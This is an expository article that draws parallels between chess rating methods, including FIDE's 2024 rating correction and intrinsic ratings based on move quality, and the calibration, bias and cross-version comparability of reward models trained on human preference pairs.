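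FIDE now uses this method for first ratings. *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (Sonas, 2024) recounts that Sonas, a consultant to FIDE, first suggested adding two draws against 1600-rated opponents more than a decade ago. FIDE's rating commission declined, partly because the number seemed arbitrary. First ratings were too extreme in both directions. Between 2010 and 2013, players who started at 1100 to 1199 gained 22 points on average in their next 15 games, while those who started above 2000 lost points. Sonas later chose 1800 as the opponents' rating by rerunning past results with different values, and FIDE approved that version to take effect in March 2024.

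Glickman gives every competitor equal numbers of wins and losses against a "phantom player" whose score is fixed at zero, and chooses how many by testing predictions on games left out of the fit. For the 2025 Major League Baseball season, the best choice was 40 wins and 40 losses per team, on top of 162 real games. This reduced the predicted chance that the strongest team, Milwaukee, beats the weakest, Colorado, from 79.7% to 70.8%. The ordinary fit already gave finite scores, so hypothetical games can improve predictions even when they aren't needed to keep scores finite.

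Adding a phantom player also connects a disconnected comparison graph, because everyone has now played the same opponent. But the method centres each separate piece of the graph on zero, so the common scale is an assumption.

### Reward gaps that keep growing

Most preference pairs have been judged only once, by one annotator, so they are like a new player who has played a single game. Shared weights limit the gap between the rewards for the two responses in a pair, but a network large enough to memorise its training pairs can keep widening nearly all of these gaps as training continues.

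The gap keeps growing, but more and more slowly, because the push on a pair falls from 0.12 at a gap of 2 to 0.02 at a gap of 4. If the two responses had separate scores, moving the gap from 4 to 5 would take about seven times as many steps as moving it from 2 to 3. The size of a gap therefore depends partly on how long training lasted, as well as on how strongly annotators preferred one response.

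Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) show in *Iterative Data Smoothing* how a single comparison can ruin a fit. In their example, three responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first response with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. The third has a 27% chance of winning that comparison, and if it does, its fitted reward is infinitely higher than the first's.

They also trained reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters and found that the loss on new pairs began to rise after one or two passes through the data. The labels came from a larger reward model, not from people, and followed its Bradley-Terry probabilities, so preferences that don't fit the Bradley-Terry formula cannot have caused the rise.

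A developer who looks only at accuracy can miss that a reward model is overconfident. Suppose the model picks the preferred response in 75% of new pairs. If the two scores in every pair differ by 1.1, which corresponds to a 75% chance, the average log loss is 0.56. If the model makes the same picks but the scores differ by 3, the loss is 0.80, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving every pair a 50% chance.

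### Early stopping, score penalties and soft labels

Early stopping is the simplest remedy. Zhu and colleagues prove that if all items start with equal scores, one step of gradient descent gives each item a score proportional to its wins minus its losses. An item with one comparison therefore stays close to its starting point. But this score is a crude estimate of quality, since an item with 600 wins and 400 losses ranks above one with 50 wins and no losses.

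A score penalty adds a term to the loss that grows with the size of the scores, usually λ times the sum of their squares. If two responses have separate scores and are compared once, the penalty keeps the gap between them finite. The gap is 1.6 (an 84% predicted chance that the preferred response wins) when λ is 0.1, and 3.4 (97%) when λ is 0.01. A phantom player has almost the same effect on scores near zero, but Glickman notes that the phantom player's penalty grows more slowly for large scores, so it shrinks the scores of exceptional competitors less.

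This kind of penalty also removes the arbitrary constant for each prompt, but only by assumption. It pulls each pair's scores towards an average of zero, whether both responses are excellent or both are poor. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists another adjustment, reward centring, which subtracts a running average from the scores. This keeps the scores near zero without narrowing the gaps between them.

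Some developers instead adjust the loss to the size of the quality difference. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *ChARM*, a paper on reward models for role-playing chatbots, that the standard loss treats near ties and clear wins alike. They subtract a margin from each score gap before computing the loss. The margin is larger when the same network, used as a text generator, gives the chosen reply a higher probability than the rejected one. Together with extra training pairs that the system selected or rewrote, this improved preference ranking by 13% over a standard Bradley-Terry model. But the loss still falls as the gap widens, at every finite value, so a margin alone does not stop the gap from growing.

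Soft labels give the probability that the chosen response won, instead of treating the win as certain. In label smoothing, the developer picks a small number ε and trains the model as if that probability were 1 − ε. The loss is then lowest when the gap between the two scores is ln((1 − ε)/ε), or 2.2 when ε is 0.1. Smoothing is another form of hypothetical games, because setting ε to 0.1 has the same effect, apart from a scale factor, as adding one eighth of a win and one eighth of a loss to every pair. *GRAM* (2025) similarly shows that smoothing amounts to a Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty for a reward model that generates its judgements as text. Its version of smoothing raised accuracy from 68.4% to 70.6% on one test and from 82.1% to 83.6% on another.

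Smoothing gives every pair the same label, however strong the preference. If several annotators judge each pair, the developer can instead use the fraction who preferred each response, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) does. A 3–1 split gives a score gap of ln 3, or about 1.1. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) also aims to reproduce such splits instead of treating the minority as noise. But small panels often agree by chance. If 75% of all annotators would prefer one response, a panel of three is unanimous 44% of the time. Unanimous labels have no finite best gap, so they still need a few hypothetical votes.

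Zhu and colleagues create soft labels without extra annotators. After each pass through the data, their method replaces each label with a weighted average of the old label and the model's current prediction. A rare pair's label moves towards one half before the scores have changed much, while the scores for a common pair fit the data before its label has moved far. In their tests, the loss on new pairs kept falling after ordinary training had begun to overfit. The developer must still stop training at the right time, because their equations have only one resting point, where every score gap is zero and every label is one half.

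### Ties and forced choices

Elo counts a draw as half a win, and Chatbot Arena's early Bradley-Terry fits treated tied votes the same way. This gives usable scores but no prediction of how often two competitors will tie. Two extensions of the Bradley-Terry model add a parameter ν for ties. With p(i) and p(j) as the strengths, the Rao-Kupper model of 1967 gives

P(i beats j) = p(i) / (p(i) + ν p(j))

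and assigns whatever is left after both sides' wins to a tie. It describes a judge who cannot tell two items apart when the difference between them falls below a threshold, ln ν. The Davidson model of 1970 gives

P(tie) = ν√(p(i)p(j)) / (p(i) + p(j) + ν√(p(i)p(j)))

and divides the remainder between i and j in proportion to their strengths. With ν = 2 in the Rao-Kupper model and ν = 1 in the Davidson model, two equal competitors each win a third of the time and tie a third of the time. The models differ when the scores do:

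| Score gap of 2 | Stronger wins | Tie | Weaker wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper, ν = 2 | 79% | 15% | 6% |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |

*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) reports that both statistical models fitted the ties in Chatbot Arena votes with an error of more than 10%. A single value of ν could not describe every pair of language models, and letting ν vary by pair cut the error about a hundredfold.

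Annotators for many preference datasets cannot record a tie. If they follow the Davidson model in the table and toss a coin whenever they see no difference, the stronger response wins 79% of the judgements, and a Bradley-Terry fit gives a gap of 1.3 instead of the correct 2. Recording the ties and discarding them before the fit would recover the correct gap. If the annotators instead follow the Rao-Kupper model, discarding ties inflates the gap to 2.5 and coin tosses reduce it to 1.8. A developer therefore needs to record ties to find out which treatment is right. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) likewise argues that a reward model fitted to forced choices can substantially misstate the strength of preferences.

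Both tie models also work as training losses. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) expresses the models' win and tie probabilities as functions of the reward gap and uses them to train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

### First moves, answer position, length and style

Annotators who must choose between equally good answers may not toss a coin. They may take the first answer or the longer one. Rating systems have a standard way to handle such advantages, because White moves first in chess and usually scores somewhat more than half the points. The statistician adds a term h for the advantage:

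P(i beats j) = σ(s(i) − s(j) + h)

when i has White, and subtracts h when i has Black. An h of 0.2, or 35 Elo points, gives White a 55% score between equal players. FIDE's formula has no such term, but tournament organisers alternate colours, so the advantage roughly cancels out. Glickman notes that home advantage in baseball can enter the model in the same way, as an ordinary covariate.

The same term can account for answer position. Suppose annotators choose the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time, so h is 0.4. If the developer randomises the order, the bias does little harm even without the extra term, since a true gap of 1 is estimated as 0.96. If better answers tend to appear first, the fit cannot separate the effect of position from that of quality. After training, the developer can drop h because a reward model scores each response alone.

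The effect of length is harder to correct for than the advantage of playing White in chess. A tournament organiser assigns the colours, but whoever writes a response determines its length, and longer responses may be better because they contain more of what the annotator wanted. Subtracting the whole effect of length would penalise useful detail along with padding.

Adding a term γ(L(i) − L(j)), where L is length, and discarding it after training, as with h, may not remove length bias from a reward model. The network can read length from the text, so it can include γL in its own score and leave the added term at zero. Both versions give the same predictions and the same loss. A leaderboard fit can separate the effect of length from a language model's score because each model has one score across many responses of different lengths. With a reward model, the developer has to add a constraint,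 such as the length penalty during training that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends, or compare responses of similar length. Balancing the data may not be enough. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which length bias appeared even after balancing.

RM-Bench, a test for reward models, measures how much style affects their choices. In its easy set the correct response also has the more elaborate style, in the normal set both responses have the same style, and in the hard set the incorrect response is the more elaborate one. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) report these accuracies in *WildReward*:

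| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 92.2% | 76.5% | 47.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| WildReward-8B | 83.5% | 78.4% | 69.7% |

Two of these models score below the 50% expected from chance when style favours the wrong answer. WildReward, which learned from users' reactions in real conversations instead of preference pairs, loses much less accuracy. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because users complain about long answers that are wrong.

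### Checking the probabilities

Because a reward gap implies a win probability, a developer can check it against results. A single score has no such meaning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that applications that need a trustworthy confidence level, such as a safety filter, must add a separate step to convert scores into probabilities. The check on gaps works as follows:

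1. Set aside a random sample of pairs before training.
2. For each pair, compute σ(gap) for the response that the reward model scores higher, its favourite.
3. Group the pairs into bins by this probability.
4. In each bin, compare the average prediction with the share of pairs in which annotators chose the favourite.
5. Average the absolute differences, weighting each bin by its number of pairs. This is the expected calibration error, or ECE.

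The second step needs care because many datasets always store the preferred response in the same position. Computing the probability for that response each time would give an observed win rate of 100% in every bin. Zhou and Biyik note that their calibration plots cover only half of the probability range because their data always put the preferred item second.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 pairs:

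| Predicted chance | Pairs | Average prediction | Observed rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 300 | 55% | 53% | 2 points |
| 60–70% | 250 | 65% | 60% | 5 points |
| 70–80% | 200 | 75% | 67% | 8 points |
| 80–90% | 150 | 85% | 74% | 11 points |
| 90–100% | 100 | 95% | 82% | 13 points |

The ECE is 6.4 percentage points, and the differences show that the score gaps are too wide. The developer can measure the excess by fitting a slope a in the formula P = σ(a × gap). Here a is about 0.58, and multiplying every score by 0.58 lowers the ECE to about 1 point without changing the order of the responses or the accuracy. In practice, the developer should fit the slope on one part of the sample and measure the ECE on another. Chess ratings have the same fault. According to Sonas, players with a 200-point lead score 68% instead of the expected 76%, which implies a slope of about 0.65.

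The ECE can make a model look better or worse than it is. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) warns that a model that always predicts the average result gets a perfect ECE, even though it cannot tell one case from another. Log loss and the Brier score (the average squared difference between prediction and outcome) reveal such a model, because both also depend on how well the predictions separate likely wins from unlikely ones. Chance keeps the ECE above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model, which would have an ECE of about 2.3 points on average in a sample like the one in the table. A low overall ECE can also hide opposite errors, such as gaps that are too wide for poems and too narrow for code, so the developer should repeat the check for each kind of prompt.

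### Calibration results from 2026

Two projects from 2026 report low calibration errors for reward models that replace the Bradley-Terry loss with ordered ratings. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) introduces OPRM, which gives each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9, taken from the probabilities a language model assigns to those digits. Training maximises the probability that the chosen response gets the higher rating. The scores cannot grow without limit because no rating can exceed 9. A second version, OPRM-RgFT, also learns from good, normal and bad labels, which steer a response's rating towards 7–9, 4–6 and 1–3 respectively.

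On the RewardBench benchmark, the ECE was 26.7% for the underlying language model, Qwen2.5-32B, 10.6% for OPRM and 5.2% for OPRM-RgFT. The test grouped the ratings into the three quality levels and compared them with reference labels that GPT-4o and people had verified, so these figures do not measure win probabilities. Those labels favour OPRM-RgFT, which was trained on labels of the same kind. The test did not include a Bradley-Terry model, so it does not show that ordered ratings are better calibrated than ordinary reward gaps.

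Peng and colleagues built WildReward from 186,000 responses in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They used a language model, gpt-oss-120b, to rate how satisfied each user was with the previous answer, based on the user's next message. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. The researchers left responses that stayed neutral out of the training data and sorted the rest into four levels, from rejection to satisfaction.

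To test calibration, Peng and colleagues fitted a slope and an intercept to WildReward's score differences on half of the pairs in the normal set of RM-Bench, then measured the expected calibration error (ECE) on the other half. The ECE was 2.8% for WildReward and 8.8% for ArmoRM, a conventional reward model. This shows that WildReward's score differences convert well into probabilities after a correction, but not that they were accurate before it. The differences also help identify doubtful cases. Keeping only the half of the pairs with a difference above 0.2 raised accuracy to 87%.

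Each of WildReward's training labels rates a single response, so the labels provide evidence about how responses to different prompts compare in quality, which comparisons within a prompt don't. On 948 held-out responses, WildReward's scores separated satisfied from dissatisfied users better than Bradley-Terry models' scores did. But the same automatic procedure produced both the training and test labels, which probably gave WildReward an advantage.

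RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 count the correct response as the winner, whatever annotators would have chosen. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tested Bradley-Terry reward models on RewardBench 2 and reported the ten best calibrated. Calibration against correct answers differs from calibration against human preferences. If annotators choose the correct answer 80% of the time, a reward model that predicts this rate perfectly will give the correct answer a probability of 80%. The model will look underconfident on these benchmarks because the correct answer always wins. A developer who wants to know whether a reward gap matches human preferences needs new human judgements.

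### A comparison with 1.8 million human votes

Christian and colleagues compared ten open reward models with human votes collected for another purpose by the website EloEverything. The site shows visitors pairs of items from Wikipedia (things, people or concepts), asks which they rank higher, and computes Elo ratings from the votes. The data covered about 7,500 items and 1,805,124 comparisons by 12,515 users. The researchers used each model to score every item as an answer to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" and compared the resulting rankings with the human one.

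Christian and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ between a reward model and the human ranking was 0.29, so they agreed on about 65% of pairs. Between two reward models it was 0.55, or about 78% of pairs. Agreement with people was weaker at the extremes, with a τ of 0.19 among the 100 items that people ranked highest and 0.08 among the 100 they ranked lowest. People ranked "Universe" first, but its average rank among the models was 320. "Black people" was around 200th in the human ranking and around 6,600th in the models'. Christian and colleagues suggest that training against harmful text may have taught the models to penalise any mention of certain groups.

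Some of the disagreement between the reward models and the human ratings comes from how they were compared. EloEverything's users are volunteers who may not represent the wider public, and they saw pictures and answered a different question from the models. Items had about 479 human comparisons on average, but some had only six. Reward models normally score full replies to a user's request, so a two-word answer such as "Sliced bread" is unlike most of their training data. These differences cannot explain why the reward models disagreed with each other on more than a fifth of pairs, since all ten scored the same items in answer to the same question.

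## Keeping scores comparable over time

Chess players complain of inflation when ratings seem to rise faster than skill, but the word covers three different faults. The first is a shift, which adds the same amount to every score. The second is a stretch, which multiplies every gap between scores by the same factor. The third is a rise in score without a rise in quality, which happens mainly when a policy trains against a reward model.

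Results inside the pool can't show whether every rating has shifted by the same amount, but they can show whether the gaps between ratings have stretched, because stretching changes the predicted scores. If every gap doubles while the players stay the same, a 100-point lead becomes a 200-point lead, and the formula predicts 76% for a favourite who still scores 64%.

Players also disagree about what it means for a rating to be stable. In *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, Regan, Macieja and Haworth distinguish between a rating as a place in the world ranking and as a level of skill. In 1981 Anatoly Karpov led the rating list with 2695. Thirty years later, 45 players had 2700 or more. A rating of 2700 therefore no longer marks a challenger for the world title, but players with that rating may still play as well as Karpov did.

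### How points enter and leave a rating pool

The total number of points in a pool changes when someone joins or leaves, or when players with different K-factors play each other. If K-factors are equal, a player who joins at 1400, improves and retires at 1900 takes 500 points from opponents and out of the active pool. The remaining players are as strong as before, but their ratings are lower.

Newcomers who start too low have the same effect. Suppose a newcomer plays at 1500 strength but enters at 1200. An established opponent rated 1500 is expected to score 0.85 per game but averages 0.5, so with K = 20 the opponent loses 7 points per game. FIDE gives newcomers a K of 40, so the newcomer gains 14. Once the newcomer has gained 300 points, the opponents have lost 150 in total. They are now slightly underrated and take points from their next opponents, which spreads the loss through the pool.

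The larger K creates points when a junior plays an adult, but not when two juniors play each other. Both juniors may have improved since their last tournament, yet one gains exactly what the other loses. According to a comment reprinted in Sonas's supplemental report, Chess Scotland has addressed this since 1976 by adding points to a junior's rating before calculating the opponent's expected score. If the addition were 50 points and K were 40, two equally rated juniors who drew would each gain 2.9 points.

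The pandemic made the problem worse, because many juniors improved at home while their official ratings did not change. Regan (2023), in *Should These Quantities Be Linear?*, gives the example of Velpula Sarayu, an Indian player who entered a Spanish tournament with a rating of 1845. Regan estimated her real strength at 2398 by one formula and 2224 by another. He calculated that each of her master-level opponents ended up about 5 points lower, whatever the result of the game, than if her rating had been fair.

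### FIDE's stretched scale

FIDE's first list, in 1971, had 592 players, all above 2200. By December 2025 the list had 528,064, according to Ghita's *Why chess ratings don't mean what they used to*. FIDE admitted the new players by lowering the minimum rating in steps, reaching 1000 at the end of 2012.

Until then, newcomers who started too low had roughly cancelled out those who started too high. Sonas found that 46% of first ratings between 2010 and 2013 fell between 1600 and 1899. From 2015 the most common first ratings were between 1000 and 1199, the range where newcomers were most underrated. Far more players now took points from the pool than added points to it.

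Ratings fell first at the bottom of the list and last among the leading grandmasters, because the leading grandmasters mostly play each other. Lower ratings therefore fell further than higher ones, which stretched the scale downwards. Sonas first called this deflation but later thought "downward expansion" was more accurate.

Sonas measured the stretch by comparing how players of different ratings performed against the same opponents. Against opponents rated about 1400, players rated about 1000 should have scored 8% but scored 19%, the score expected of a player rated 1144. Players rated about 2000 performed at only 1731 against the same opposition. The two groups were therefore 587 points apart by their results, compared with 1,000 on the published list. He tried eight or ten methods, and with all of them the real differences between players rated below 2000 came out at about 60% of the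 published ones.

Inverting the Elo formula turns the 68% that favourites with a 200-point lead score across the whole list into an effective lead:

effective gap = 400 × log₁₀(0.68 / 0.32) = 131 points

A published lead of 200 points thus behaved like one of 131. Some of this shortfall would occur even on a correct scale, because ratings contain random error and a player with a large published lead is more likely than not to be currently overrated. Regan judged that such errors would produce a discrepancy about as large as the one left after Sonas's proposed changes.

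Elo updates should gradually narrow rating gaps that are too wide. At K = 20, a favourite who scores 68% over ten games instead of the expected 76% loses 16 points. Sonas argues that underrated newcomers arrive too fast for the updates to correct the gaps. The favourites' shortfall against their expected scores grew in each period he examined, from 2008 to 2023.

Grandmaster Bartłomiej Macieja offered another explanation. Juniors improve and older players decline, so in games between them favourites would score below expectation even if the rating scale were sound. In response, Sonas reworked some of his calculations around players aged 20 to 38, whose actual and expected scores both averaged 55.2% from 2015 to 2021, but he still recommended the full correction.

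The evidence for deflation at the top is less certain. The number of players rated 2200 or more stayed between 20,000 and 21,000 every January from 2010, while the rest of the list grew enormously. Sonas takes this as a sign that deflation had reached the masters. But in 2011 Regan and colleagues had fitted an ordinary population-growth curve to nearly the same count and predicted that it would level off at about 22,250, with no change in what a rating meant. Both accounts explain a plateau, but the count then shrank for five years in a row. That fits deflation better, because a curve of that kind levels off without turning down.

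### The 2024 correction and its results

On 1 March 2024 FIDE raised every standard rating below 2000 by 0.4 × (2000 − R), where R is the old rating. This is the same as

new rating = 800 + 0.6 × R

so a player at 1000 moved to 1400, one at 1500 moved to 1700, and one at 1950 gained only 20 points. The order of the players stayed the same, but every gap below 2000 shrank to 60% of its former size. Two players at 1500 and 1700 became 1700 and 1820. The formula had given the stronger one 76%, and it now gave 67%, close to the 68% that Sonas had observed across the list.

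The correction affected about 350,000 players, or 85% of the list, and added about 70 million points. Sonas estimated the total deflation at about 110 million points. He reran the games of 2022 and 2023 as if FIDE had made the change in January 2022, and about two-thirds of the favourites' shortfall disappeared. Much of the rest came from ratings above 2000, which were also too spread out but were not changed by the formula. FIDE also raised the minimum rating to 1400, added the two hypothetical draws to first ratings, and restored a rule that caps rating differences at 400 points, as it had proposed (FIDE, 2023). Sonas wanted the higher minimum because deflation quickly returned in his simulations when ratings below 1400 were still allowed.

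Otto Milvang, a Norwegian arbiter and member of FIDE's technical commission, objected that the change would reset past deflation without preventing it in future. As TarjeiJS reports in *FIDE Adjusts Ratings For 350,000 Players In Major Change*, Milvang argued that talented juniors would still enter underrated and take points from established players, and that the new minimum would make ratings between 1400 and 1600 highly unreliable. He also pointed out that the average rating was 1803 in Germany and 1298 in India, and that nobody could tell how much of this difference was real. FIDE's formula turns those two ratings into 1882 and 1579, which shrinks the gap from 505 points to 303 whether or not the gap was correct.

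Most of the published results since then come from Vlad Ghita, a chess coach who blogs as vladchess and wants FIDE to modernise its system. *FIDE rating changes* (vladchess, 2024) found mild continuing deflation in the first seven months. The average rating of players aged 20 to 38 fell by 3 points. New players entered at 1571 on average. The average first rating in 2023 was 1331, which the formula converts to 1599, so newcomers started slightly lower than before despite the hypothetical draws. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups of newcomers may have differed in strength.

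*FIDE Ratings Revisited* (vladchess, 2025) reports that by June 2025 the average rating was falling by about a point a month and many players were at the 1400 minimum. The falling average is weak evidence of deflation, because about 3,500 people were joining the list each month. If the average were 1700, adding that many newcomers at 1571 to a list of half a million would lower it by 0.9 points a month even if every rating were accurate.

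Changes in individual players' ratings are more informative. In data up to the end of 2025, Ghita found that players under 18 gained points more slowly after the reform, which suggests that their first ratings are now closer to their real strength. Players aged 35 to 49 still lost a few points, and those over 50 lost the most, though ageing explains part of that.

Ghita's figures also support Milvang's point about countries. In 2025 more than 80% of FIDE-rated games were between players from the same federation. Using nearly 200,000 games between players from different federations, Ghita estimated that Vietnamese players were underrated by 101 points and Swiss players overrated by 64. This implies that a Vietnamese player would have an expected score of 72% against a Swiss player with the same rating. The comparison graph is connected, but the links between countries are so weak that each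 country's ratings still have a partly separate zero point, which a single formula for the whole list cannot correct.

### Measuring chess strength by the moves

Detecting a shift in the whole rating scale requires a measure that does not depend on a player's opponents. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) bases such a measure on the quality of the player's moves.

Regan and Haworth had a strong chess program, Rybka 3, evaluate up to 50 possible moves in each position. A statistical model then gave each move a probability, with lower probabilities for worse moves. The model has two parameters for the player: sensitivity, which governs how small a difference between moves the player notices, and consistency, which governs how reliably the player avoids poor moves. The researchers fitted these parameters to games in which both players' ratings were within about 10 points of a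 round number, such as 2400. If a level position offers only two moves and one is 1.7 pawns worse than the other, the fitted model predicts that a 2700 player chooses the worse move 7% of the time and a 2200 player 12%.

Regan and colleagues then used the parameters to compute the average error that such a player would make per move on a standard set of positions. A straight line converts this into a rating:

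intrinsic rating = 3571 − 15,413 × average error

The error is measured in pawns, after an adjustment that gives mistakes less weight when one side is already ahead. An error of 0.0689 corresponds to a rating of 2509, and each additional thousandth of a pawn lowers the rating by about 15 points.

They fitted the line to games from 2006 to 2009 and applied it to earlier games as well:

| Official rating | 1976–1979 | 1991–1994 | 2006–2009 |
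|---|---|---|---|
| 2600 | 2609 | 2609 | 2589 |
| 2500 | 2547 | 2537 | 2528 |
| 2400 | 2406 | 2406 | 2435 |
| 2300 | 2257 | 2248 | 2304 |

If ratings had inflated, players with the same official rating would have played better in the 1970s than in the 2000s. Players rated 2500 and 2600 did play better in the 1970s, by about 20 points, but those rated 2300 and 2400 played worse. Regan and colleagues concluded that there had been no overall inflation. Their finding is compatible with the deflation that Sonas describes, because the table covers strong players before most of that deflation.

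Regan later tested Sonas's proposal in the same way. Between 2000 and 2800, the share of moves that match a chess program's top choices rises in a nearly straight line with rating. Below 2000, players choose better moves than that line predicts. Extending the line downwards implies that players rated 1000 should have been rated about 1335 by one measure and 1400 by another. Sonas had reached 1400 from game results alone, so two unrelated kinds of evidence supported a similar correction.

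Move quality also has weaknesses as a measure. Regan's model may favour quiet positional play over sharp attacks, because it counts a player's own errors but not the difficulties they set for the opponent. The current version also uses ratings from 2010 to 2019 as its reference, so it can detect drift since then but cannot show that the scale was right at the time. *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess* (2026) nevertheless proposes using move quality directly in Elo updates, which would make the ratings themselves depend on a program's evaluations.

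Draws provide another outside measure, because strong players draw more often than weak ones. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, analysed 3.9 million games from 2015 to 2023. After a much stronger free chess program appeared in September 2020, the draw rate rose from about 24% to 28%, while the median rating slipped from 1951 to 1928. Players rated 2000 now drew as often as players rated 2144 had before the pandemic, and players rated 1700 as often as players once rated 1906. These two pairs of numbers define a straight line:

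old-scale rating = 557 + 0.79 × new rating

The paper suggests that better programs helped players at every level improve, and that ratings missed this because everyone's opponents improved too. Rating deflation would also make players at a given rating stronger. Gradual deflation does not fit the timing, since the draw rate was flat from 2015 to early 2020, but juniors who returned from the pandemic underrated could account for part of the change.

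### What changes when a developer retrains a reward model

Retraining a reward model can shift all its scores up or down, because the training data do not fix the zero point. It can also change how spread out the scores are, which depends on the length of training and any score penalty. Both changes can happen even if the new version ranks every response as the old one did.

Changing annotators can also change the spread of scores. If last year's annotators chose the better of two responses 73% of the time, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is 1. If a more careful team chooses it 88% of the time, the gap is 2, even though the responses haven't changed. New annotators may also prefer different things, such as shorter answers, and so change the order of the responses as well as the scale.

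Developers usually collect new comparisons on responses from the latest policy, which has much the same effect as replacing the players in a chess pool. If a developer sets the average score in each new dataset to zero, an old response will score lower as the policy improves, even though its quality has not changed. The average stays at zero, so it hides the improvement, as ratings did in chess.

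If the average reward rises from 1.2 under one version of the reward model to 4.3 under the next, the increase may come entirely from the change of scale. A developer who saved the old policy's responses can avoid part of the problem by rescoring them with the new version, since a shift then affects both policies equally. But stored thresholds, monitoring charts and training settings still use the old scale. For example, if every reward gap grows by 60% and the developer keeps the same penalty for moving away from the original policy, the penalty has only about 63% of its former weight relative to the reward.

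### Linking two versions with an anchor set

An anchor set is a fixed group of items that holds the scale in place from one refit to the next. Reward models suit this method better than chess does, because players improve and age while a saved response stays exactly the same. A developer can link two versions as follows:

1. Choose a few hundred prompts of every kind the model will score, with at least two saved responses to each that range from poor to excellent. Keep them out of all training data.
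2. Score the whole set with both versions.
3. Compute the slope by comparing the typical size of the gaps between responses to the same prompt. The ratio of their root mean squares works better than an ordinary regression, which gives too small a slope when the versions disagree.
4. Compute the shift that makes the two averages equal after applying the slope.
5. Look at the responses that fall far from the line, and repeat the fit for each kind of prompt.
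6. Ask current annotators to compare some of the anchor pairs again, and to compare new responses with old ones.

Here is a small invented example with four prompts:

| Prompt | Old version: better, worse | Old gap | New version: better, worse | New gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 0.5 | 1.5 | 5.3, 2.7 | 2.6 |
| B | 1.0, −1.0 | 2.0 | 3.5, 0.5 | 3.0 |
| C | 3.0, 0.0 | 3.0 | 6.7, 2.0 | 4.7 |
| D | 0.5, 0.0 | 0.5 | 2.9, 1.9 | 1.0 |

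The squares of the old gaps add up to 15.5 and those of the new gaps to 38.85, so the slope is √(15.5 / 38.85) = 0.63. The average score is 0.75 in the old version and 3.19 in the new one, which gives a shift of 0.75 − 0.63 × 3.19 = −1.26. The conversion is therefore

old-scale score = 0.63 × new score − 1.26

and it brings every anchor response within 0.1 of its old score.

If both policies answered the same prompts, their averages can now be compared. The new policy's average of 4.3 converts to 1.45, so its real lead over the old policy's average of 1.2 is 0.25 instead of 3.1. If the lead is similar on every prompt, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers the new policy's response is 56%, compared with 96% when calculated from the raw scores.

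The conversion shows only that the two versions agree on the anchors. Both may still make the same mistakes on new responses, which fresh human comparisons can reveal. Suppose annotators compare the two policies' responses to 1,000 prompts and prefer the new policy's response 520 times. The 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 55%, so the predicted 56% is probably too high, and the new policy may be no better than the old one. With only 250 comparisons, the interval around the same 52% would be twice as wide and would include both 50% and the predicted 56%.

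Repeating the old anchor comparisons helps separate a change in the model from a change in the annotators. If last year's annotators preferred one response to another 73% of the time and this year's prefer it 80% of the time, the correct gap between the two scores has grown from 1.0 to 1.4, and a new version with a gap of 1.4 matches its annotators' preferences. If the annotators still prefer it 73% of the time, the extra 0.4 comes from training.

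A single straight line may not be enough to convert scores between versions. FIDE needed a formula for ratings below 2000 but no correction above that, and Ghita's figures suggest that each country would need its own shift. A new version of a reward model may likewise score code higher and poems lower than the old one did. A separate shift for each kind of prompt keeps old thresholds usable, but it cannot show whether a given score means the same quality in code as in poetry, because the constant for each prompt was arbitrary in the old version too.

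Anchor sets also become less useful over time. Responses that were excellent two years ago may now all look poor, so the set no longer covers the range where the policy operates. The developer can replace part of the set at each refit and score old and new items with both versions of the reward model. While enough original items remain, linking each version directly to the original scale is safer than linking it to the previous version, because errors accumulate along a chain. If every link has an independent error of 0.05 in the shift, a chain of nine links has an error of 0.15.

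### Reward centring and joint calibration

Reward centring is a simpler way to set the zero point, but subtracting a running average does not make scores comparable over time. If the average covers the policy's current responses, it rises as they improve, so the average centred score stays near zero. Subtracting the average score of an anchor set instead keeps the zero point fixed.

Some developers also control the spread by dividing the scores by their standard deviation, but the standard deviation depends on how varied the responses are. If the policy's responses become more alike and the standard deviation falls from 2 to 1, the standardised gap for a raw gap of 1 between two responses doubles from 0.5 to 1. The predicted preference for the higher-scoring response then rises from 62% to 73%, although neither response has changed.

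Joint calibration ties preference scores to questions with checkable answers, much as Regan tied ratings to the quality of moves. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DualEval*, apply it to rating language models. Each model has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty b and a sharpness a, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability:

P(success) = σ(a × (θ − b))

For benchmark questions, the fit compares this probability with whether the model answered correctly. For open-ended questions, a reward model scores the responses, and the fit compares the models' success probabilities with the reward gaps. The fit estimates a single set of abilities from both kinds of data.

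Li and colleagues tested 18 language models and then replaced their own reward model, trained on more than five million human preferences, with a weaker public one. They measured how well the resulting rankings of the 18 models agreed, using a rank correlation that equals 1 for identical rankings:

| Questions | Reward scores only | Joint fit |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.42 | 0.96 |
| Mathematics | 0.62 | 0.99 |
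| Other knowledge | 0.35 | 0.84 |

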